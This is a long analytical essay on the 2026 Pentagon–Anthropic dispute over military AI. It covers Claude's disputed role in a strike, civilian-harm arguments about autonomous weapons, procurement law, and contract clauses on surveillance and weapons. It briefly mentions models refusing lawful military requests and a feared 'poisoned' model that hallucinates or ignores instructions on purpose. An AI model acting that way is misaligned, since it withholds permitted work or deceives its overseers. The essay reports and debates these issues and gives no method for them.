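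Claude's role in the strike is unknown. Claude was built into Maven, and The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents while Maven itself suggests targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in selecting the target. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If Anthropic could not find out how Claude was used, it would have had trouble noticing a breach of its own limits.

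David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. If so, Minab was not an attack by a fully autonomous weapon, and Anthropic's limit would have allowed it. A fully autonomous weapon using the same database would have hit the same school, with no one in a position to question the target. But the people in that position in February didn't stop the strike. Minab is therefore at least as strong an argument for better data and more time for review as it is for a rule that a human must make the final choice.

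Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. Palantir may see a business opportunity here, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection.

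### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

A machine does not panic, get tired or want revenge. It also doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, because losing a drone costs only money. If the crew of the *Vincennes* had been less frightened, or had relied on their computer's altitude reading, 290 people might have lived. If machines became better than people at telling military targets from civilian ones, a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths.

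Albergotti compares the question to self-driving cars, which cause fewer fatal accidents than human drivers but lose public support after a single crash. The comparison is fair about public opinion but less useful for judging safety. Self-driving cars drive the same streets every day, nobody tries to fool them, and outsiders can count their crashes. Armies fight enemies who adapt, and they may take months to release their findings about a single strike, as the Pentagon has with Minab. Even if autonomous weapons are safer, nobody can show it without reliable counts.

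A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee less harm. Expected civilian harm is roughly

number of attacks × chance of a wrong target × harm per wrong target.

If people carry out 1,000 attacks and get 2% of them wrong, they hit 20 wrong targets. If autonomy halves the error rate but lets the force carry out 3,000 attacks, it hits 30. The number of attacks did grow quickly in Iran, where the campaign had struck 13,000 targets after a month. Feldstein told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. More attacks might still save lives overall if they ended a war sooner, but he said the war in Iran had not supported that theory.

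### Missile defence and the disputed exchange

The case for autonomy is most convincing in missile defence, where automatic systems such as the Phalanx have been in service for decades. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 150 kilometres in the 90 seconds of Michael's Golden Dome scenario. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that AI might distinguish a warhead from a decoy and pick the right interceptor for the warhead's trajectory.

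Missile defence in space doesn't need to be as reliable as targeting on the ground. There are few bystanders in space, so attacking a decoy mostly just wastes an interceptor, while doing nothing might lead to the destruction of a city. A defence that worked 70% of the time would be far better than none, but that success rate would be unacceptable for a drone choosing targets in a town.

It is less clear why the Pentagon needed Claude for this. Purpose-built software already tracks and intercepts missiles, and Anthropic's limit did not stop the Pentagon from using it. Michael answered that he could not foresee everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

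Accounts of Michael's exchange with Amodei about shooting down a missile differ. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates it to early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In the defense official's version, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Michael asked about an intercontinental missile, and the meeting took place in January.

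In March, Michael gave his own account to Pirate Wires. He said Anthropic's side had answered that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". He said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

Anthropic's spokesman denied that Amodei had told officials to ask permission. He told Albergotti that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have let Anthropic's models support missile defence and similar uses. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. At the February 24 meeting with Hegseth, Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

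The unpublished drafts would probably show what Anthropic offered. Both sides may be partly right, since someone may have said "call us" about a scenario nobody had thought through, while the written draft already contained an exception or soon would. The accounts also differ on dates and missiles, so people may have merged two conversations.

Even by Michael's account, Anthropic kept agreeing to exceptions, including one for a laser that would defend a base against a drone swarm while its personnel slept. Michael objected to having to ask, and told Pirate Wires that he could not know every exception a department of three million people would need. That is a good reason not to negotiate scenario by scenario, but the two sides could have written one exception for defences against incoming missiles and drones. Directive 3000.09 already treats some of those defences as a separate category. The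 harder disagreement would then have been about swarms sent to find and attack people on the ground. An interceptor in orbit provides very little evidence about how reliable those swarms would be.

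## Who should set the limits: elected governments or suppliers

Emil Michael objected to having to ask Anthropic for exceptions on both practical grounds and principle. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, he described how he thinks rules for the military should be made: "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply." He would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", which he said "is not democratic".

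Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, thinks elected governments should set the limits. Wiblin quotes him asking: "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" According to *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he thinks that defence companies that set limits stricter than the law on whom they work with are asking for a "corporatocracy". Luckey has a commercial interest here, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. In a Hoover Institution (2026) interview, he describes how Anduril beat Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop Grumman to build the Air Force's first autonomous fighter jet, and a general norm against autonomous weapons would hurt his business.

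Voters control the armed forces only through the people they elect. They can vote out a president who uses military AI badly, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other suppliers could also set limits that people who like Anthropic's two limits would hate. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, imagines that a more normal administration in 2029 uses xAI's models and xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be able to stop using xAI, and most of Anthropic's supporters would probably agree.

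People who argue about democracy and military AI often merge three questions: whether a supplier may set terms, whether the Pentagon is wise to accept them, and whether the state may punish a supplier that won't drop them. Declining to buy from a supplier is different from denying that it may set terms, and very different from punishing it. Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic can keep its limits and the Pentagon can find another vendor, but "neither side gets to conscript the other".

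### Whether a supplier may set terms

American procurement law allows suppliers to limit how the government uses their products. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches the subject at George Washington University, writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors impose such restrictions "all the time". When an agency buys commercial software in the usual way, the vendor's standard terms are the starting point, and the vendor need not give the government broader rights than it gives other customers. The Pentagon made its four 2025 AI awards through a more flexible kind of agreement whose terms the two sides negotiate, so Anthropic could ask for limits and the Pentagon could refuse them.

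Ordinary software licences are a slightly weaker precedent than they seem, though. They mostly restrict things like copying and the number of users, which hardly matter to a general planning an attack. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, argued on a Hoover Institution (2026) podcast that "all lawful use" is an abnormal term too, since a contract for a missile doesn't contain it. This supports Anthropic only weakly, because the missile's manufacturer never proposed to limit the targets, so the contract doesn't need the phrase.

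A better answer to Michael is that the government had already agreed to the limits. According to Ball, the Biden administration accepted them in the summer of 2024, in a contract for classified work, and the Trump administration kept them when it expanded the deal a year later. Michael told Pirate Wires that the Biden officials who signed were "asleep at the wheel", but that doesn't explain why the Trump administration kept the limits. A government that accepts a limit is using its authority, much as it does when it signs a treaty. A later government that regrets the choice shouldn't be bound by it forever, but Anthropic's agreement was for only two years.

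Michael's description of lawmaking also doesn't fit the Pentagon's own "any lawful use" term, which Hegseth ordered in a memo without a vote by Congress. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this way of making rules "regulation by contract" and objects that such agreements lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. She notes that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar term that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies.

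Ball concedes some truth in the charge that Anthropic was making public policy through a contract. But the Pentagon was doing the same thing, and for every AI supplier at once. Hegseth, unlike Amodei, answers to an elected president, so the two are not equals. Still, one defense secretary can issue a memo and the next can withdraw it. That is executive discretion, which falls well short of the process of bills and signatures that Michael described.

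Luckey's example of corporate power is Google, which left Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested in 2018. He says that kind of refusal could give Silicon Valley executives more power over foreign policy than the president has. But Google's executives decided only what their own company would work on. Maven continued without Google, and by 2026 Palantir's Maven system was helping to select targets in Iran.

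Public opinion is awkward for Luckey, who wants these decisions to be "in the hands of the people". Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans favored, by almost two to one, letting AI companies limit what the military does with their products. However, a poll doesn't give Amodei a mandate, and the same public had elected the president who opposed him.

### Who decides what a civilian is

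Luckey also argues that even an innocuous limit, such as "you cannot target innocent civilians", gives the supplier some say in government policy. Someone has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and he thinks Anthropic's framework would give the company a part in those decisions.

Suppose an air force plans to bomb a factory that makes artillery shells. The factory is a lawful target, but the workers inside are civilians, who are protected from direct attack, in the ICRC's wording, "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Every Casualty Counts' *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarises the ICRC's tests for direct participation. One is that the person's act must cause the harm in a single step, not through some unspecified future operation. A shell harms nobody until a soldier fires it, so the worker who filled it keeps that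 protection.

The other two words, "innocent" and "target", are harder to define. "Innocent" has no settled meaning in this part of the law, and some people would say that anyone who makes shells is not innocent. "Target" could mean aiming at the workers or knowingly killing them.

| Reading of the clause | Day raid, 300 workers inside | Night raid, 20 workers inside |
|---|---|---|
| "Target" means aim at, and the pilots aim at the factory | Allowed | Allowed |
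| "Target" includes knowingly killing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Innocent" excludes people who make weapons | Allowed | Allowed |

None of these readings matches the law. For a factory that stores weapons, Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, mentions attacking at night, when the workers are away, as a precaution. If a night raid on the shell factory would do the same military damage at no greater risk, the day raid would probably be unlawful. The night raid would be lawful unless 20 deaths were excessive compared with the military advantage. Luckey is right that a short, harmless-looking clause can contain a major policy decision.

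But elected leaders have not settled these questions either. The Pentagon has changed its Law of War Manual itself, without a vote in Congress. Under the 2015 edition, harm to "workers in munitions factories" would not prohibit an attack under the proportionality rule, according to Just Security, so a planner could have left all 300 workers out of the calculation. After outside lawyers criticised this passage, the Pentagon removed it in 2016, and under the revised text planners "must consider" such civilians, Just Security reports. The 2016 edition still held that the law does not presume a person to be a civilian. A later update reversed that, according to Lawfare.

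A contract could take its definitions from the law and leave disputes to a court or an arbitrator. The supplier would then not define any terms, but the clause would add little to existing law. Luckey's argument is therefore strongest against limits that go further than the law, as Anthropic's did. Mass domestic surveillance has no settled legal definition that a contract could use.

It also matters who can act on a definition. Tillipman points out that under lawful-use terms the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", and that a contractor who disagrees may wait months or years for a decision. Much the same would probably happen with a clause the supplier wrote. If an officer thought the factory raid complied with it, the raid would go ahead and the lawyers would argue afterwards. The supplier could overrule the officer during the operation only if it controlled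 the software, using a model that refused the task or a filter that blocked it.

### Dependence on one supplier

Michael worried about that kind of control. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that after the Maduro raid Michael wondered what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one", leaving troops at risk. The Pentagon had no alternative supplier. Michael also feared that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it hallucinated on purpose or ignored instructions.

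These are serious risks, but an "any lawful use" clause would do little about most of them. Servers can fail and saboteurs can act whatever the contract allows. A model might also refuse a lawful request because of its training, even if the supplier had promised it wouldn't. A second supplier would help with all of these problems. Michael seemed to recognise this, since he brought in OpenAI and xAI and said, "I need redundancy."

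Amodei answered that a limit agreed in advance is different from a veto over operations. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". If planners know years ahead that they can't use Claude in a fully autonomous weapon, they can build the weapon around something else, but they can't do that if they have to call the supplier during an attack. This is why the disputed exchange about missile defence mattered so much to Michael.

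Amodei's distinction works only if the limit is clear. Someone has to interpret a vague limit during an operation, and if that person works for the supplier, the supplier in effect has a veto. Anthropic could have answered much of Michael's objection by agreeing that the military's interpretation would apply during an operation and that the two sides would settle any dispute afterward. This would have required Anthropic to trust the Pentagon only temporarily.

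A sudden withdrawal was less likely than Michael's account suggests. Fortune, citing Defense One, reported that removing Claude from defence systems could take months. The Washington Post, as cited by Tillipman, reported that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was available. The Pentagon ended the relationship, then went on using Claude. In March, Michael said that the Pentagon would make exceptions to the six-month phase-out for sensitive operations, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*.

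The Pentagon also accepted some of the same risks from OpenAI. OpenAI says it runs its models only on its own cloud and keeps "full discretion" over the safety systems around them, including classifiers, programs that monitor how people use the models. Washington Technology calls this ironic, because OpenAI may have more practical control over military use than a written ban would have given Anthropic. Whether it does depends on whether the Pentagon can override those systems, and the relevant contract language is not public.

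### Many suppliers, many terms

After reviewing Anthropic's contract, Michael said it contained "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, which are attacks with physical weapons such as bombs. He told Pirate Wires that such a contract belonged with an insurance company, not the Department of War. Breaking Defense notes that Anthropic's general usage policy also ruled out "battlefield management applications". Michael said he wanted guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications".

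His objection had merit, since a planning tool that a military can't use to plan attacks doesn't meet its needs. But Ball says that Anthropic agreed to drop many of its restrictions during the negotiations and insisted on keeping only two. By February 2026, the objection to the 25 pages applied mostly to terms that Anthropic was willing to change.

Luckey worried about the suppliers that would come next. If every company could have its own provisions, he told Axios, planners would have to ask whether each operation complied with "five different companies' versions" of the limits. An operation that used all five companies' models could do only what all five allowed. Armed forces do sometimes manage with similar arrangements. In Afghanistan, NATO commanders had to work around dozens of national caveats, restrictions that allied governments put on their own troops. But commanders hated the caveats,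 and those at least came from elected governments rather than suppliers.

The Pentagon can't negotiate every use with each of its thousands of suppliers, but it usually doesn't need to, because a company that sells boots or radar parts has little reason to ask for limits. Only a handful of companies make the most capable general-purpose models. The harder problem is that their models end up inside other companies' products. Claude reached the military partly through Palantir, and Tillipman notes that a separate agreement between the developer and the integrator may govern how such a model is used. An officer could then be bound by terms that the Pentagon never negotiated. A short standard list of permitted exceptions, the same for every AI supplier, would solve most of these problems, though the Pentagon wanted uniform terms with no exceptions.

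### Systems in which models are replaceable

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a technical remedy. They define decision sovereignty as the state's ability to keep control over what a model's output may be used for, which model gets which task, when versions change, what the system refuses, what records it keeps, and who approves the final action. An officer can make the final decision on every strike and still lack this control if the supplier has already determined which options the officer sees.

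A supplier can shape those options without meaning any harm. It may build refusals into the model, or release an update that changes how the model answers. It may threaten to withdraw, or keep the military from finding out why the model refused a request. Over time, officers may get used to what one supplier's model will and won't do.

In Wei and Shu's design, the state owns the software that connects users to the AI models. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of intercepted radio messages. The software sends the request to one company's model, and if that model refuses or is offline, it sends the request to another company's model. It converts either model's answer into the same format, applies the military's own rules, records which model and version produced the answer, and passes the result to a person. Before buying a system, the military would ask whether the mission could continue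 if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

Wei and Shu proposed this system but did not build or test it. Replacing a model is also harder than changing a battery, because two models can return answers in the same format but make quite different mistakes. The military would have to test both in advance and train people to use both. A spare model would also not help if every supplier objected to the same use. That is possible, since hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. But Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

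If Altman is right, replaceable models would resolve much of the democratic objection, because no single company could stop the military from doing something lawful. For the same reason, any single company's limits would be much less useful to the public. Rozenshtein already thinks Anthropic's stance can't constrain the government, because the government will get unconstrained AI from someone else, which is partly why he wants Congress to act. A supplier's limit can still delay a use, raise its cost or draw attention to it.

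Wei and Shu's design keeps authority with people by not letting a model's output directly trigger the use of force. The Pentagon might not like this feature. A government that adopted the whole design to free itself from suppliers would impose on itself something close to Anthropic's weapons limit.

### Whether Anthropic's own line is consistent

Some critics think Anthropic has no coherent principle to defend. In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Rutter, a retired US Army officer, calls the company's position "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He points out that Anthropic agreed to let the military use its models for missile and cyber defence. Its models also supported the campaign in Iran, which he says struck more than 1,700 targets in 72 hours. He argues that a company comfortable with these uses can't claim moral authority when it objects to autonomous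 targeting and domestic spying.

Anthropic's reasons for the weapons limit were largely about risk management, and Amodei presented them that way. A company can think a war is justified, or leave that judgement to the government, and still think its product is too unreliable to choose targets alone. Missile defence fits this reasoning because an interceptor has few bystanders to hit. The surveillance limit rests instead on the view that a government should not turn such a tool on its own people, which someone can hold while supporting foreign wars. Rutter also accuses Amodei of writing private contract terms instead of calling for public rules on military AI, but Amodei told CBS News that Congress should act.

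A blog post from the opposite side, flyingpenguin's *Amnesty International Report Leaves Door Open for Anthropic Murderbots*, is harder to answer. It argues that Anthropic forbade the machine to pull the trigger but let it choose who dies, with a human who may have only 90 seconds to object. If people approve nearly everything a model proposes, a supervised system differs very little from a fully autonomous one. Anthropic's limit depends on whether a human makes the decision, which a contract can describe, but it barely addresses whether that human has time to think.

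Ball thinks that if the two protections mattered enough to risk the company, Anthropic should have refused in 2024 to sell the military anything until Congress had written them into law. Refusing would have been cleaner and would have avoided the dependence that later alarmed Michael. But it would also have meant giving up the legitimate uses, possibly for years, while another company sold the Pentagon a model with no limits.

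The charge of inconsistency matters to whether the Pentagon should rely on Anthropic's judgement. It matters much less to whether Anthropic may set terms, because sellers don't need a coherent moral philosophy to decline a sale. Rutter proposes an independent panel of industry, military, legal and civil society representatives to set binding standards. Voters wouldn't elect most of the panel's members either, so its authority would have to come from a statute.

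### Whether the state may punish a refusal

Amodei accepted the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors. A University of Oxford commentary points out that the administration could have terminated the contract or invited new bids. It went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had compared the threatened designation to a secondary boycott, in which one party pressures others to stop dealing with its opponent. Eight of the ten biggest American companies reportedly used Anthropic's products.

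The broadest defence of this kind of pressure is based on how powerful the technology is. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, called Anthropic's concerns "legitimate" but its position "intolerable". As Wiblin summarises the argument, Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and no government would let a private company build up such power and then set conditions. On this view, the company must either accept subservience or expect the state to try to destroy it.

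Wiblin replies that this may predict how governments behave without justifying it. He adds that a government with this fear would presumably regulate the whole industry, whereas the Trump administration punished one company and signed a deal with its competitor. His reply is convincing about the administration's motives in 2026, but it doesn't resolve Thompson's broader worry, which will become more pressing as the models improve.

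Democracies do sometimes compel people to serve through the draft, and the United States can compel companies through the Defense Production Act. Legislatures voted for both powers, which is the standard Michael himself proposed. Tech Policy Press argues that the powers the Pentagon threatened to use were not meant to force a company to accept contract terms it had rejected. It was for the courts to decide whether the law allowed the designation, but even a lawful punishment would need a better reason than the company's refusal of a sale.

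Luckey told Axios that he would have been even more forceful. In the same interview, he said that somebody could probably have obtained equivalent policies "by talking about it in exactly the right way", without annoying the wrong people. If he is right, the Pentagon punished Anthropic partly for how it presented its position, and that is hard to justify as a defense of democracy.

Punishment also affects companies that were never in the dispute. Tillipman argues that suppliers who are afraid to negotiate won't object when the government proposes terms that are bad for the government itself. Ball worries about customers abroad. When he worked in the White House, he used to tell foreign governments that buying from Microsoft was different from relying on Washington, because the company was separate from the state. He says foreign buyers distrust Chinese technology companies because everyone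 knows the Chinese government treats them as assets of its military.

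## What the contract clauses say and what they allow

The wording of a contractual limit on military AI can allow much more than the announcement suggests. OpenAI's published red lines include "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract extract published beside them rules out only "independently" directing such weapons, and only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets, so the extract allows much that the red line forbids.

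### What comes from a contract and what from a summary

Nobody has published the text of Anthropic's two exceptions. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post from early March 2026 that draws on public and private sources, reports that the 2025 contract flatly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and also prohibited autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it).

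According to Emil Michael, one clause of the Pentagon's counter-offer said the military would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", but only "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those last two words would let the Pentagon avoid the commitment. The Pentagon might reasonably decide that an off switch was inappropriate because an enemy could use it, and the clause would then require nothing. By the blog post's account, the Pentagon later agreed to drop most uses of the phrase. The talks failed because it insisted on using Claude to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans.

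OpenAI has published two paragraphs of its contract and two sentences of an amendment. It has only summarised other, equally important terms, including its "full discretion" over its safety systems and the exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the NSA. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, says he does not believe the NSA exclusion is in the contract. Such an exclusion would presumably keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson is not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but if the exclusion is in the contract, OpenAI could prove him wrong by publishing it.

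A contract document released by the government may not be the version that was signed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a released version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract that required models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon removed it, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. In the later amendment for classified networks, the government blacked out everything under the heading that had contained the requirement.

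On April 28, Google confirmed a deal for classified work that permits "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes a sentence that covers two uses of Google's system: mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons, with the choice of targets expressly included. Under it, the system "should not be used for" either purpose unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". This is broader than OpenAI's text in one respect, because it mentions target selection. But lawyers normally write "shall not" to create a duty, and "should not" may be only advice. The oversight condition could also apply to surveillance, in which case the sentence would allow mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight and control.

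According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies. The German broadcaster DW lists seven, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. The announcement referred to "lawful operational use". The terms probably vary, since Google's wording differs from OpenAI's, although The Decoder presumes that the others accepted OpenAI's terms. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

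### What happens to a use that nobody foresaw

A contract can list the uses it permits or the uses it forbids. If it permits "all lawful purposes", the military may adopt a new use without amending the contract, unless a law or a listed exception forbids it. If it permits only listed tasks, the military needs an amendment to add another. The difference matters more for a language model than for most products, because each new version can do things the negotiators never discussed.

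A contract that allows all lawful use may also restrict what the supplier can build. *A Tale of Three Contracts* reports that negotiators believe the supplier may not then design its safety systems to refuse lawful requests unless the contract makes an exception. OpenAI evidently thinks its safety systems may refuse whatever crosses its red lines. Whether OpenAI is right depends on how the unpublished clauses fit together.

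A clause that allows only "lawful" uses of AI also permits a lot, because courts have decided so little about what is lawful. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer argues that a use that is only arguably illegal would not breach such a clause, and that very few uses of AI in national security are clearly illegal. One example is a fleet of drones stationed around the world, each with orders to attack a country's leader if it judges that this would serve American interests. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal, but that the Pentagon would have a plausible legal argument that it isn't, even if the drones carried nuclear weapons.

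### Whether the clause fixes the law as it stood at signing

OpenAI said publicly that later changes in law or policy would not loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published contract extracts do not freeze the law as it stood at signing. When a contract refers to the law, it normally means the law in force when someone acts. Parties who want only the law on the date of signing to apply add a "freezing clause". These clauses are fairly common in international investment agreements, but the published extracts contain none.

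Howard and Versweyveld also cite Supreme Court cases about contracts made before Congress changed the law. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held in 1911 that the railroad could no longer honour the Mottleys' passes. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished those rules. The banks' agreements required them to follow "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld infer from the case that such words include future statutes.

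These cases support the argument against OpenAI less than they appear to, because they concern laws that later forbade what a contract had promised, while OpenAI's critics worry about laws that later permit more. If Congress legalised some form of surveillance, the Pentagon could still keep a promise not to use one company's model for it, and the promise would not restrict Congress. In *Winstar*, the Court also held the government liable to the banks for breaking its promise, so a well-drafted freezing clause might offer some protection. The better argument against OpenAI is that its contract doesn't seem to include such a clause.

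Its best counterargument rests on the sentence about testing, which cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023. Howard and Versweyveld call the sentence only a statement of fact about the directive. A court might disagree, because courts try to give every sentence in a contract some effect, and there is little reason to include a date if any later version would also apply. *A Tale of Three Contracts* also gives some support to this reading but says the directive is little practical barrier anyway.

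The revision that the president ordered in June 2026 could shorten the required tests. If the date fixes the standard, a weapon that uses OpenAI's model would still have to pass the 2023 tests. If it doesn't, the shorter tests would be enough. The ban on independently directing weapons has no date, so it would cover less if the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI made the same point about the whole extract, saying that the Pentagon has to follow only the law and its own policy, which it can change.

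### OpenAI's surveillance amendment, phrase by phrase

The first text of OpenAI's contract required the military to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other authorities, and forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. According to Axios' *Scoop*, this wording would not have covered location, browsing and financial records that the government buys from brokers. After a public backlash, Sam Altman asked Michael to rework the contract, and on March 2 OpenAI published two more sentences.

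The clause's first sentence bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people. The prohibition also covers the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names three of them. A government lawyer could argue that the ban therefore covers only surveillance that those laws prohibit. OpenAI answers that the amendment "makes explicit" that nobody will use its tools for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's reading fits the text better, since a ban on surveillance that is already illegal would add nothing. But executive branch lawyers have won secret approval for stranger readings, such as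 the one that allowed the bulk collection of phone records.

Critics worry most about the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract, which a former Pentagon official told The Intercept was a "get out of jail free card". When the NSA picks up Americans' messages while listening to foreigners, the government calls the collection incidental, even though it knows in advance that this will happen. James Clapper added "Not wittingly" when he denied bulk collection to Congress in 2013.

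Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, applies the problem to data the military buys. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the purchase covered 980,000 Americans, and the military could say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

OpenAI does not appear to have defined the word publicly. But some such word is hard to avoid, because without one the military would breach the contract whenever a foreign suspect under surveillance phoned someone in Chicago. A stricter clause could forbid surveillance that the military *knows* will include large numbers of Americans, which would cover the prayer app.

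In a post that *A Tale of Three Contracts* reproduces, Carson interprets the next phrase, "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", as an "evil" Pentagon general counsel might. In that role, he argues that "surveillance" is a technical term in FISA that roughly means intercepting communications, so analysing purchased records is not surveillance. He also argues that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single query about "who went to the mosque in Tulsa" would be neither. Laperruque adds that the government has long maintained that searching data it already holds is not surveillance, even when an analyst searches for a particular American.

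OpenAI's best reply is the wording about "commercially acquired" information. It covers the "use" of purchased data as well as its purchase, and it would have no effect if using such data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring. Altman said OpenAI wanted to make this point "especially clear". Carson himself thinks the amendment goes beyond current law if both sides act in good faith. He also notes that the Pentagon only "understands" the limit this way, whereas a firmer draft would prohibit the conduct. That seems a smaller weakness, because an understanding that both parties put in a contract is strong evidence of what they agreed.

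Mulligan's public replies were less reassuring than the contract text. When someone asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon acquire or analyse commercial data at scale, she answered that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Pentagon, which has long bought such data, disagrees. If OpenAI's negotiators shared her belief, they may not have realised how much this wording mattered.

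The phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" also excludes undocumented immigrants and foreigners who are in the country legally but temporarily. The former CIA lawyer, who points out that it covers only citizens and green-card holders, suspects that this is deliberate. The military could, for example, build a profile of every foreign student in Ohio without violating the clause.

The Pentagon's reasons for agreeing to the amendment are unclear. If its talks with Anthropic did collapse over bulk data on Americans, it gave OpenAI a written limit on the same subject three days later. Public pressure may have persuaded it that the concession was worth making, or its lawyers may have thought, like Carson's imaginary colleague, that they were conceding very little. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, so the lawyers'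 reading matters more than the company's.

### Four cases

The table applies the wordings to four uses. Anthropic's column relies on reports of its contract, and the others on quoted text.

| | Anthropic's exceptions | OpenAI, first text | OpenAI, amended | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query for people who visited a certain mosque | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed with an analyst in charge |
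| Drone swarm whose operator approves only the mission | Probably forbidden | Allowed if Pentagon policy allows it | No change | Depends on "appropriate" |
| Missile interceptor that fires by itself | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed if Pentagon policy allows it | No change | Probably allowed |
| Incidental collection of Americans' messages | Probably allowed in part | Allowed within existing rules | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

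An analyst with a purchased file of phone locations might ask a model to list the phones that were at a Tulsa mosque on Friday. The model would search everyone's records but return perhaps 200 people. Anthropic's exception concerned *mass* surveillance, and the Pentagon could argue that 200 people are not a mass. Anthropic would presumably answer that the search covered the whole city. OpenAI's amended text covers this case more clearly because it doesn't depend on the word "mass", and its ordinary meaning includes a deliberate search of purchased data for worshippers. A determined lawyer could still use Carson's argument about persistence to contest that reading.

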